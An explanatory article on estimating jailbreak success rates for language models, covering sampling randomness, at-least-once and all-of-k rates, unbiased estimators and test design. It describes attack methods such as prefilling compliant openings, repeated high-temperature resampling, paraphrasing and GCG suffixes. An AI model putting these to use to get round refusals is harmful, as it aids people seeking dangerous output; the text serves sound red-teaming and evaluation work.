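# Estimating jailbreak success rates when a model's failures are random

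## Why the same jailbreak attempt can fail once and succeed the next time

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece partly at random. Developers train these models to refuse requests for harmful material, such as help with fraud or weapons, and many add filters that block dangerous requests or answers. A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model produce output that the training or filters should prevent. Because of the randomness, a model that refuses a jailbreak may comply when someone sends the same text a minute later. A single attempt shows only one of several possible outcomes, but it is more useful to know how probable each one is.

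The target model is the model under attack, together with its settings and filters. An attempt consists of one input, one response and one verdict on that response. A judge decides whether the attacker succeeded. The judge may be a person or a written rule, but in large tests it is usually a second language model that reads the response. The per-attempt success probability, p, is the chance that one attempt on a given prompt succeeds. The attack success rate, or ASR, can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of harmful requests that yield at least one success, so an ASR figure is nearly useless without a label showing which is meant.

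Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe an attempt as a chain of steps. An attacker turns a harmful request into a prompt, the target model responds to the prompt, and the judge scores the response as 1 (success) or 0 (failure). Chance can enter at every step, so they treat the whole chain as a single Bernoulli trial, like one toss of a coin with unknown bias. Suppose a test has m harmful requests, and an attempt at request i succeeds with probability pᵢ. With one attempt at each request, the expected attack success rate (ASR) is the average of the pᵢ. With k independent attempts at each, all k fail on request i with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, so the expected share of requests with at least one success, written ASR@k, is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.

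The probability that a jailbreak attempt succeeds, p, varies from one request to the next, and the average attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show this variation. Suppose one set has 100 requests that each have a p of 2%, and another has two requests that always succeed and 98 that never do. Both sets have an expected ASR of 2% on a single attempt. After 100 attempts at every request, the expected share of requests that have succeeded at least once (ASR@100) is 87% for the first set and still 2% for the second.

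### How a 2% chance arises

Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software running the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and then the model scores the vocabulary again.

Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters this draw. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, the token's probability is

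P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

At temperature 1, the sampler draws each token with the probability the model assigns to it. A lower temperature widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens, and a higher one narrows it. Temperature 0 is shorthand for greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token.

Here is an invented model facing an invented harmful request at temperature 1, with only four possible first tokens.

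| First token | Chance of drawing it | Chance that the response then complies | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" (as in "I can't help") | 90.0% | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| "Sorry" | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Sure" | 1.5% | 90% | 1.35% |
| "Here" | 0.5% | 40% | 0.20% |
| Total | 100% | | 2.00% |

Two thirds of the 2% success rate comes from responses that open with "Sure", which the model does 1.5% of the time. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) would always pick "I" and, if the most likely continuation is a refusal, would always refuse, so a tester using it would measure a success rate of zero. The chance of "Sure" falls to about 0.03% at T = 0.5 and rises to about 5% at T = 1.5.

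In the example, the first word strongly influences the rest of the response, and there is good evidence that openings matter this much in ordinary chat models. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, and 96.1% of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When they forced its responses to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", that share fell to 2.1%. This suggests that a response that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal, even without safety training.

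When Qi and colleagues supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer to safety-trained models, the rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied opening grew longer. They also compared the token probabilities of versions with and without safety training along the same harmful answers, and found most of the difference in the first few tokens. They concluded that safety training had mainly taught these models how to begin a response. If so, when random sampling happens to miss the usual refusal opening, little stops the model from completing a harmful answer. A later paper, *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025), builds on the same idea and calls the opening tokens of a refusal "safety trigger tokens".

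Unlike Llama-2, many current models are reasoning models, which write a long stretch of working (their "thinking") before they answer. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open reasoning models and found little sign that thinking gives a model time to recover from an unlucky start. For each prompt, they generated eight stretches of thinking, cut each one off after its first fifth, and generated eight final answers from each shortened stretch. The average disagreement among the eight answers was below 0.2, on a scale where 0 means they always agree on whether to refuse and 1 means they split evenly.

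The first word seems to matter much less in these models. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict refusal or compliance from the model's internal state at the first thinking token. Depending on the model, it ranked a random refusal above a random compliance 84% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that saw only the word at that position did little better than guessing. The internal state at the end of the prompt, before the model had drawn any token, already contained the signal. This is consistent with the prompt alone pushing p close to 0 or 1 for many requests, and chance deciding the ones in between. The low disagreement after a fifth of the thinking can't separate those two groups, since a prompt with p near zero would produce agreement whatever that first fifth contained.

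### Sources of randomness

Token sampling, the random draw described above, adds a lot of variation between attempts. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested small open models on 876 harmful prompts, using five random seeds (numbers that fix the draws) at each of several temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose verdict changed between seeds was 5.1% at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1.

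Testers can choose the temperature for open models, but not for some of the newest commercial ones. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, tells them to remove the temperature setting unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none", an option GPT-6 Astra does not offer. Documentation from LiteLLM, a third-party tool for calling many companies' models, lists a similar restriction for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which returns an error for any temperature other than the default. Testers of these models have to accept the amount of randomness the provider has built in, which is the same amount ordinary developers get.

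**Numerical variation in serving.** Rounding partly explains Larsen's 5.1% at temperature 0, where greedy decoding involves no random sampling. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model adds many numbers for each token, and adding them in a different order gives very slightly different scores. When two tokens are nearly tied for the highest score, this can change which one is chosen, and every later token then depends on the changed text.

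In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He argued that the order changes mainly because server load varies. A server processes incoming requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. The answer one person receives therefore depends very slightly on how many other people are sending requests at that moment. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem. Another popular explanation is that a graphics chip does many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable sequence. He argued that this is mostly wrong, because the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same chip, gave exactly the same result every time.

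In a demonstration, Horace He sent the harmless prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as the physicist's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When He replaced the relevant routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts matched. The fix makes the model slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, now has a deterministic mode built on this work, so testers can remove this source of randomness if they run an open model themselves, but generally not if they reach a model through a company's servers.

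Responses to the same prompt often differ in wording without changing the refusal verdict. Larsen found that, at temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five byte-identical responses to only 17.6% of prompts, but the verdict changed on just 9.2%. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical responses to 73.4%. The two models differ too much for a figure from one model to be applied to another.

Some automated attacks randomly change the prompt before every attempt, down to individual characters, and keep trying until one succeeds. Each version of the prompt has its own chance of success, so p becomes the average of those chances over all the versions the attack might generate.

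The probability p of a harmful response can differ enormously between wordings of the same request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used Grok-3 to write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, with no attempt at trickery. ItMoreover estimated p for every version by importance sampling, which can estimate very small probabilities with a modest number of runs. For one request, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million in the original wording to 19% in the worst paraphrase. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the difference slightly, but it would hardly produce a factor of 200,000, and direct sampling from the worst versions did produce harmful responses sooner. So a test that repeats one fixed wording can miss most of the risk from an attacker who varies it, even if the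 test estimates p for that wording perfectly.

A judge that is a language model can give different verdicts on the same response, because it also samples tokens and runs under varying server load. Larsen isolated this effect by looking only at prompts where all five responses were identical, so any change of verdict had to come from the judge. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku at its default temperature of 1, gave mixed verdicts on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and on 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

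Setting the judge's temperature to 0 doesn't fully stop its verdicts from changing between runs. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature 0, then repeated the procedure unchanged. The outcome (win, loss or tie) changed on 21.2% of prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point because the changes nearly cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts whose outcome changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. A judge of jailbreaks will probably change its verdict less often than this, because deciding whether a response is harmful is less of a close call than choosing the better of two similar answers.

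*MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, rescored identical outputs three times and got very similar average scores. Yorke's averages also barely moved. A steady average is reassuring for an ASR over many attempts, but much less so for whether a request ever succeeded, because one mistaken "yes" is enough to count the request as a success, whatever the verdicts on the other attempts. A judge may also be consistently wrong, which is a separate problem from randomness and one that repeating the verdict doesn't reveal.

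### Ten thousand tries at the same request

Angell and colleagues also measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it checks only one response per request. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and sent them as written, with no jailbreak technique, to five safety-trained open models. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature 1, for more than three million sampled responses per model. The benchmark's judge model scored each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and Angell and colleagues counted scores of 0.75 or above as harmful.

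| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In the greedy test, Olmo-3-7B failed on only one of 313 requests, so a reader could easily have concluded that it refuses everything. Resampling found harmful responses to 55 more. The right-hand column shows the share of requests that drew a harmful response at least once, so the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is not the chance that it complies with a harmful request. One harmful response in 10,000 gives an estimated p of about 0.01%. That risk looks negligible for a single user, but even if p were one in a million, a service that receives a million requests a day would give one harmful answer a day on average.

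Which of the two models looks safer depends on how many times an attacker is assumed to try each request. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied in the greedy test. Under repeated sampling, Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request, and by 10,000 Llama-3.1-8B was ten percentage points worse. A reversal like this can happen whenever one model has more requests with a tiny but nonzero p. A request with a p of one in 5,000 has about a 2% chance of producing at least one harmful response in 100 samples and an 86% chance in 10,000.

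The table somewhat overstates the effect of repetition. The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of responses, so part of the rise may come from switching away from greedy decoding. A single response at temperature 1 would have been a cleaner baseline. Angell and colleagues also acknowledge that judges are fallible. With 10,000 responses per request, a judge that wrongly marks one harmless response in 10,000 as harmful would produce a false success on most requests.

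All five models are small and open, and the largest, Phi-4, has about 14 billion parameters. None of them reasons before answering, and every test was a single request with a single reply. The big commercial models of late 2026 are far more capable and often have additional filters, so these percentages can't be used to estimate theirs. The experiment does show that these five models, from four developers, could refuse a request on the first try and still give a harmful answer within the next 10,000 tries.

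## Choosing which success rate to estimate

Papers on jailbreaks use "attack success rate" for several different quantities, and the same model can look safe on one and alarming on another. The table gives formulas for the four that matter most and applies them to the two invented sets of 100 requests from the previous section, treated here as two models. Model A has a p of 2% on every prompt, while model B always complies with two prompts and never with the other 98.

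| Rate | Formula | What it describes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean per-attempt rate | (1/m) Σ pᵢ | Expected harm from ordinary use | 2% | 2% |
| At-least-once rate (ASR@k) | (1/m) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ] | A persistent attacker | 87% at k = 100 | 2% at any k |
| All-of-k rate | (1/m) Σ pᵢᵏ | A reliable exploit | 0.04% at k = 2 | 2% at any k |
| Worst-prompt rate | max pᵢ | The worst case | 2% | 100% |

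An attacker who tries each of the 100 prompts 100 times sends 10,000 requests and can expect about 200 harmful responses from either model. A's harmful responses would cover about 87 of the prompts, while B's would all be to the same two prompts, with 100 for each. Someone who needs a jailbreak to work every time would still rather attack B. B is probably also easier to repair, since its developer has only two prompts to deal with.

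**Mean per-attempt rate.** Multiplying this rate by the number of harmful requests a service receives gives the expected number of harmful responses, if the test prompts resemble real requests. Common kinds of request need more weight in the average than rare ones. A tester who runs each prompt 100 times and averages the verdicts gets a more precise estimate of the one-attempt rate, not an ASR@100. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a paper about AI agents, criticizes many papers for reporting only a one-attempt rate, often from a single run, and for rarely saying how many runs they used.

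**At-least-once rate.** ASR@k grows quickly with k even when p is small. If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400 (*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, 2026). The formula assumes that p is the same for every attempt, so it doesn't fit an attacker who learns from each refusal and changes approach.

ASR@k also assumes that the attacker can recognize a success. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used the same rate, called pass@k, for programming problems in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They pointed out that it amounts to letting an all-knowing helper pick the best of k answers. Programmers can run automatic tests to find a working answer. Someone who asks for dangerous instructions may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, in which case ASR@k overstates how much k attempts help them.

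**All-of-k rate.** *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer service AI agents, introduced this rate as pass^k because a company wants such an agent to succeed every time. For jailbreaks, a high all-of-k rate means that someone could build the exploit into a tool or sell it to people who won't retry. A defender may care about the share of prompts that a model refuses all k times, which is 1 − ASR@k.

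**Worst-prompt rate.** *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines the worst-query risk as the highest p among all the prompts a model will receive. It also defines two related measures. The first is the share of prompts with a p above some threshold. With a threshold of 50%, that share is 0% for model A and 2% for model B. The second is the chance of getting at least one harmful response when each prompt is sent once, 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), which is 87% for A and 100% for B. This chance can be high even when every p is low, because the small risks add up across many prompts.

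The worst-prompt rate is easy to overestimate. Suppose a tester runs each of model A's 100 prompts ten times and reports the highest success rate. There is about an 80% chance that at least one prompt succeeds twice or more, so the tester would probably report 20% or higher when the true worst-prompt rate is 2%. Running the highest-scoring prompts again would reveal the mistake. The worst-prompt rate also depends on how many prompts the tester tried, since adding prompts can raise the maximum but never lower it.

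### Why the mean rate can't be converted into the others

Putting a published mean rate into the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ can greatly overstate ASR@k. For model B, it turns 2% into an ASR@100 of 87%, when the true figure is 2%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* warns against this calculation, as do Milletarì and Kundu (2026) in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Milletarì and Kundu calculate the rate for each task first and then average the results.

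Models A and B are the two extremes. For any set of prompts with a mean rate of μ,

μ ≤ ASR@k ≤ 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ  and  μᵏ ≤ all-of-k rate ≤ μ.

For a given mean success rate μ, ASR@k is highest when every prompt has the same p and lowest when every prompt either always succeeds or never does. The all-of-k rate is lowest in the first case and highest in the second. If the mean rate is 2%, ASR@100 can be anywhere from 2% to 87%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives the lower limit on the all-of-k rate, μᵏ, for any attempts that share a hidden condition affecting their success. It recommends treating a large gap between the all-of-k rate and μᵏ as a sign that the attempts are not independent repeats with one fixed probability.

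Real models fall between the extremes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed repeated jailbreak attempts on several companies' models, using 159 prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. On each prompt, the success rate approached 100% about as fast as the formula predicts. For most of the models, the average over all prompts approached it far more slowly, because a small fraction of prompts had a very low p and took many attempts to succeed. Two models with the same mean rate can differ a lot in how many such prompts they have.

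### When two attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that published attack success rates often can't support the conclusions drawn from them. They say a meaningful comparison needs both conceptual coherence, which means that the two figures estimate quantities worth comparing, and measurement validity, which means that each figure measures the quantity it is supposed to measure. They illustrate conceptual coherence with a medical trial. If a new treatment's two-year survival rate is higher than the old treatment's three-year rate, that doesn't show the new treatment is better, and enrolling more patients wouldn't fix that.

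Their main example is a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. Huang's team reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for GCG, which automatically searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a prompt. Generation Exploitation leaves the prompt unchanged and varies sampling settings such as temperature. For this method, Huang's team drew eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per prompt, and had a scoring model pick the most promising one for the judge. For GCG, they drew one response per prompt. The 0.89 is therefore close to an ASR@392, while the 0.31 is a one-attempt rate.

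A prompt with a p of 1% has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. If every response had the same chance of success, a chance of 0.6% would have been enough to produce the 0.89. With 392 responses per prompt, GCG's success rate could have stayed at 0.31 or risen to nearly 1, depending on how p varied between prompts, so we can't tell from the two figures which attack is better. As a fairer test, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest trying 392 of the 500 candidate strings that GCG goes through for each prompt and counting a success if any one works.

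When Chouldechova and colleagues had the judge evaluate all the responses instead of only the one the scoring model ranked highest, the success rate rose only modestly. In this case, at least, an attacker with an imperfect way of recognizing success would lose little.

They also checked whether the sampling settings made the model more vulnerable. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts from the Llama 2 chat models at every setting. On the 13B model, the one-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose steadily with temperature. Raising the temperature lowered p for many prompts and lifted it slightly above zero for others, which made the model less like B and more like A.

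Chen and colleagues had seen a similar effect in code generation. One of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 when it had a single attempt at a problem, and at 0.8 when it had 100. A persistent attacker may therefore do best at a different temperature from the one at which a single attempt is most likely to succeed.

Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, counting a success if any of about 50 tries on a prompt worked. Their baseline was the unmodified prompt, sent once. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 tries too. On Llama 2 7B Chat, at a temperature of 2.0, at least one try succeeded for 83% of the 160 requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others below 60%. Resending the unmodified prompt may therefore have worked nearly as well as the best jailbreak and better than most of them.

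The 0.83 and 0.88 come from different judges, so the small gap between them means little. Chouldechova and colleagues expected the two judges to agree on most responses. They recommend that anyone who reports an at-least-once rate for a new jailbreak show that the jailbreak beats plain resampling with the same number of attempts.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these figures don't show how easily the models of late 2026 can be jailbroken. But the arithmetic applies to any model that sometimes complies and sometimes refuses, and giving one attack 392 chances and another only one would be just as misleading today.

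A separate problem, one of measurement validity, is that some of Chu's 160 supposedly harmful prompts aren't harmful. One asks how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts on political activities with the OpenAI policy they were meant to violate. Answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Part of both the 0.83 and the 0.88 therefore probably comes from questions that a well-behaved model could answer. Neither number is a good measure of danger, though the comparison between them can still be fair.

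Comparisons between categories of harm have a similar weakness. A model may show a higher success rate for fraud than for hate speech only because the fraud prompts were milder. A judge that makes more mistakes on one model's responses than on another's can also make two equally safe models look different.

Papers have used "Top-1" for different success rates. Chu and colleagues used it for a rate that lets the attacker use a different successful attack on each request. Yu and colleagues, who developed the GPTFuzzer jailbreak, used it for the success rate of the single best attack template, applied to every request. If one template works on half of the requests and another works on the other half, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%. A tester who picks the best template and scores it on the same requests tends to overstate how well it works on new ones.

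### Rankings can reverse as k grows

Which of two attacks looks stronger can depend on the number of attempts, even when both get the same number. Suppose attack X succeeds half the time on 40% of the prompts and never on the rest, while attack Y succeeds 10% of the time on every prompt.

| | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR@k of attack X | 20% | 35% | 39% | 40% | 40% |
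| ASR@k of attack Y | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% | 99% |

X is twice as successful as Y on the first attempt, but Y overtakes it at the fifth because X soon runs out of prompts it can break, while Y does not.

Feng and colleagues found a reversal like this when they attacked OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini with the 159 HarmBench requests. One attack, ADV-LLM, uses a language model trained to write text that is added to the end of a request. The other, text augmentation, changes letters and capitalization at random. ADV-LLM succeeded more often on a single attempt, but text augmentation had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. After 1,000 attempts, text augmentation had succeeded on 93% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75%. Anyone comparing only single attempts would have misjudged which attack was more dangerous, at least when the attacker can automate the process. As described earlier, Angell and colleagues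 saw the safety ranking of two models reverse in the same way.

Sometimes a difference disappears instead of reversing. Milletarì and Kundu compared two versions of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on about 500 business tasks. One version had received extra training, which raised its mean success rate by 4 to 15 percentage points in each of five business areas. With five attempts per task, the difference in the at-least-once rate was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 attempts, the two versions were almost indistinguishable on that rate. The trained version still had a higher all-of-k rate. The training had mostly made the model more consistent at tasks it could already do some of the time.

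If a safety patch cuts p from 10% to 5% on every prompt, it halves the mean rate, and ordinary users will see half as many harmful responses. But ASR@100 falls only from nearly 100% to 99.4%, so someone willing to make 100 attempts would barely notice the patch. A tester who doesn't know how persistent attackers will be should calculate ASR@k at several values of k.

### Estimating ASR@k from n reruns

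The simplest way to estimate ASR@k is to make exactly k attempts on each prompt and count the prompts with at least one success. This works, but the estimate is noisy because each prompt contributes only a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues recommend making more than k attempts and using all of them. They made 200 attempts per problem to estimate rates for k up to 100.

Suppose n reruns of a prompt produce c successes. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n reruns, where C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient, and C(n − c, k) of those choices contain only failures. The share of choices with at least one success is

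1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

and averaging this over the m prompts gives the estimate of ASR@k. If n − c is less than k, every choice includes a success and the formula gives 1. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the test its average equals the true value.

A common alternative is the plug-in estimator, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, which treats the observed success rate as if it were p. With ten reruns, one success and k = 5, the unbiased estimator gives 1 − 126/252 = 0.50, while the plug-in gives 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. The plug-in is lower because it amounts to drawing five times from the ten reruns with replacement. The same failure can be drawn more than once, which makes the sample less likely to include the one success.

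If the true p is 10%, the true ASR@5 is 0.41, and the plug-in estimate matches it. But ten reruns at that p won't always produce exactly one success. The next table covers the other outcomes.

| Successes in 10 reruns | Chance of this result | Unbiased estimate of ASR@5 | Plug-in estimate of ASR@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.92 | 0.83 |
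| 4 or more | 1% | 0.98 on average | 0.93 on average |
| Average over all results | | 0.41 | 0.35 |

On a single prompt, either estimate can be far off, and the choice between them hardly matters. Over hundreds of prompts, the random errors largely cancel out, but the plug-in's bias remains. This bias shrinks as n grows, so a tester who reruns each prompt more times will tend to report a higher ASR@k for the same model. Chen and colleagues found that the bias hadn't fully disappeared even when n was more than five times k.

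The all-of-k rate also has an unbiased estimator, C(c, k) / C(n, k), which *τ-bench* gives alongside the one for the at-least-once rate. The plug-in estimate, (c/n)ᵏ, errs in the other direction here and makes an exploit look more reliable than it is. With eight successes in ten reruns and k = 5, the plug-in estimate is 0.33 and the unbiased estimate is 0.22.

For large n, the binomial coefficients become too big for ordinary computer arithmetic. Chen and colleagues avoid this by simplifying the ratio and multiplying it out term by term:

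C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) × (1 − k/(n − c + 2)) × … × (1 − k/n).

The product has one factor for each success. For one success in ten reruns and k = 5, it is 1 − 5/10, which gives the 0.50 above. With no successes, the product has no factors and equals 1, so the estimated ASR@k is 0 for every k, although p may well be above zero. The estimate requires n to be at least k, so estimating ASR@1000 from 100 reruns requires a further assumption about how p varies between prompts.

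## Designing the runs: independent repeats and the split between prompts and reruns

The formulas for ASR@k assume that each rerun of a prompt is independent and has the same chance of success, p. Testers therefore have to keep the target model unchanged and start every attempt afresh. They also have to decide how to divide a limited number of attempts between prompts and reruns. With 1,000 attempts, they could test 1,000 prompts once each or 100 prompts ten times each, and the better choice depends on which success rate they want to estimate.

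### Keeping the target model unchanged

Small details of the setup can change a success rate a lot. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama-3.1-8B with GCG, the automated search for character strings described earlier, and changed one detail of their reference setup at a time. GCG succeeded at least once on 77% of the requests in the reference setup, and on 85% with another version of the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's text from the model's. The rate was 71% when they stored the model's weights at lower precision, and 47% when they removed the system prompt, the standing instructions before a conversation. The smaller differences may be partly chance, but a tester who changes any of these details partway through a test is no longer estimating a single p.

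*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists what evaluators should record. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It builds on draft guidance that NIST, the US standards agency, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guide does not cover jailbreak testing, but its advice on records applies just as well there. This table adapts that advice to repeated attempts.

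| Part of the test | What to fix and write down |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, the company serving it, numerical precision if known |
| Prompt | Full text sent, including system prompt and chat template |
| Filters | Which input and output filters are switched on |
| Sampling | Temperature, other sampling settings, reasoning effort |
| Seeds | A different recorded seed for each rerun, if the model accepts seeds |
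| Judge | Model version, instructions and settings |
| Code | Version of the test program |

The serving company and the model version both matter. Two companies can offer the same open model with materially different abilities, and a general name such as "latest" can start pointing to a new model during a test.

The log should hold the prompt, full response, verdict, judge's output and time for every attempt, including failed ones. With the full responses, another judge can rescore the test later without new attempts. Timeouts, error messages and suspended accounts need their own label, since counting them as refusals makes the model look safer than it is. The Network also recommends doing a small trial run first, labeled to keep its results separate from the final ones.

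### When repeats are not independent

A tester can collect 100 responses to a prompt without making 100 independent attempts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found this fault in their own work. One of their attacks put each request into a fixed template, and the target model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so the 100 stored responses to a request differed only because of numerical variation from batching. The fault wasn't visible in the responses themselves, since all of them really came from the model. Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature to 1 and reran the whole experiment.

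Copies like these can badly distort ASR@k. Suppose every prompt has a p of 10%, and a tester stores 100 exact copies of one attempt at each. About 10% of the prompts will show 100 successes and the rest none, so the estimated ASR@100 will be about 10%, when the true figure is almost 100%.

To catch the fault, Zhang and colleagues divide the number of distinct responses to a request by the number of draws, and take the median over all requests. After the repair, the ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main experiments. For comparison, Horace He's 1,000 runs at temperature 0, described earlier, produced 80 different texts, a ratio of 0.08. Zhang and colleagues treat a low ratio as a warning rather than an error, because a filter usually returns the same stock refusal whenever it blocks a request. A model that often refuses in one short sentence will also lower the ratio. A tester can distinguish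 the fault from repeated refusals by requesting a short story 20 times through the same program. No filter should block that request, so 20 identical stories would point to a fixed seed or stored responses.

Stored responses are a common reason that reruns aren't independent. Many testing tools store each response and return it when the same request comes up again, which saves money in ordinary use. Testers need to switch this off or give each rerun its own cache entry. The prompt caching that model companies offer is usually harmless here, because it reuses the model's processing of the input but still draws a new output.

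Using the same seed for every rerun can produce copies of the same response. Listing a different seed for each combination of prompt and rerun keeps the attempts separate and lets someone else repeat the test, although an exact repeat may still be impossible. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls fixed seeds brittle because they work only on exactly the same model.

A deterministic filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, so if it blocks a prompt once, it will block it on all 100 runs. The estimated success rate of zero is correct for that exact prompt, but the 99 reruns don't show whether the filter would block another wording of the same request. To find that out, a tester has to vary the wording.

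The company serving the model may also react to the test. Beyer and colleagues point out that a long series of nearly identical prompts looks suspicious and is easier for a company to filter. If the company restricts the account after the 300th attempt, every later attempt may fail for a reason unrelated to the prompts. Where possible, testers should arrange an exemption with the company. If they want to include blocking because a real attacker would face it too, they should measure it separately, as a property of a whole series of attempts.

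Such changes are easier to see if the tester runs the test in passes, sending every prompt once per pass in a new random order. A success rate that falls from pass to pass suggests that something has changed. If the tester instead finished all the reruns of one prompt before starting the next, a block that began halfway through the test would make the later prompts look safe.

Some attacks change their approach after every refusal, so the fifth attempt depends on the first four. Independent repeats therefore require restarting the whole attack with no memory of earlier runs. Ten runs of an attack that sends up to 20 messages give ten independent outcomes, not 200. Even with a fixed prompt, each attempt needs a new conversation with any memory feature switched off, or earlier refusals will be in the model's context.

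### How prompts and reruns affect precision

Suppose a tester draws m prompts at random from a large pool and runs each n times. A prompt's observed success rate may differ from the pool average because the prompt is easier or harder than average, and because its n runs may, by chance, succeed more or less often than its true rate.

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures both effects. The first contributes Var(p), the variance of the true success probabilities between prompts. For the second, a single attempt at a prompt has variance p(1 − p), and averaging n independent attempts divides that by n. The variance of one prompt's observed rate is therefore Var(p) + E(p(1 − p))/n, where E means the average over the pool. Averaging over m independent prompts divides the total by m:

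Variance of the mean rate = [Var(p) + E(p(1 − p))/n] / m.

Adding prompts reduces both parts, while adding reruns reduces only the second. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value.

If the mean success rate μ is 0.1 and the standard deviation between prompts is 0.2, then Var(p) = 0.2² = 0.04. It follows that E(p(1 − p)) = μ(1 − μ) − Var(p) = 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05.

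| Prompts (m) | Reruns (n) | Total attempts | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.95 |

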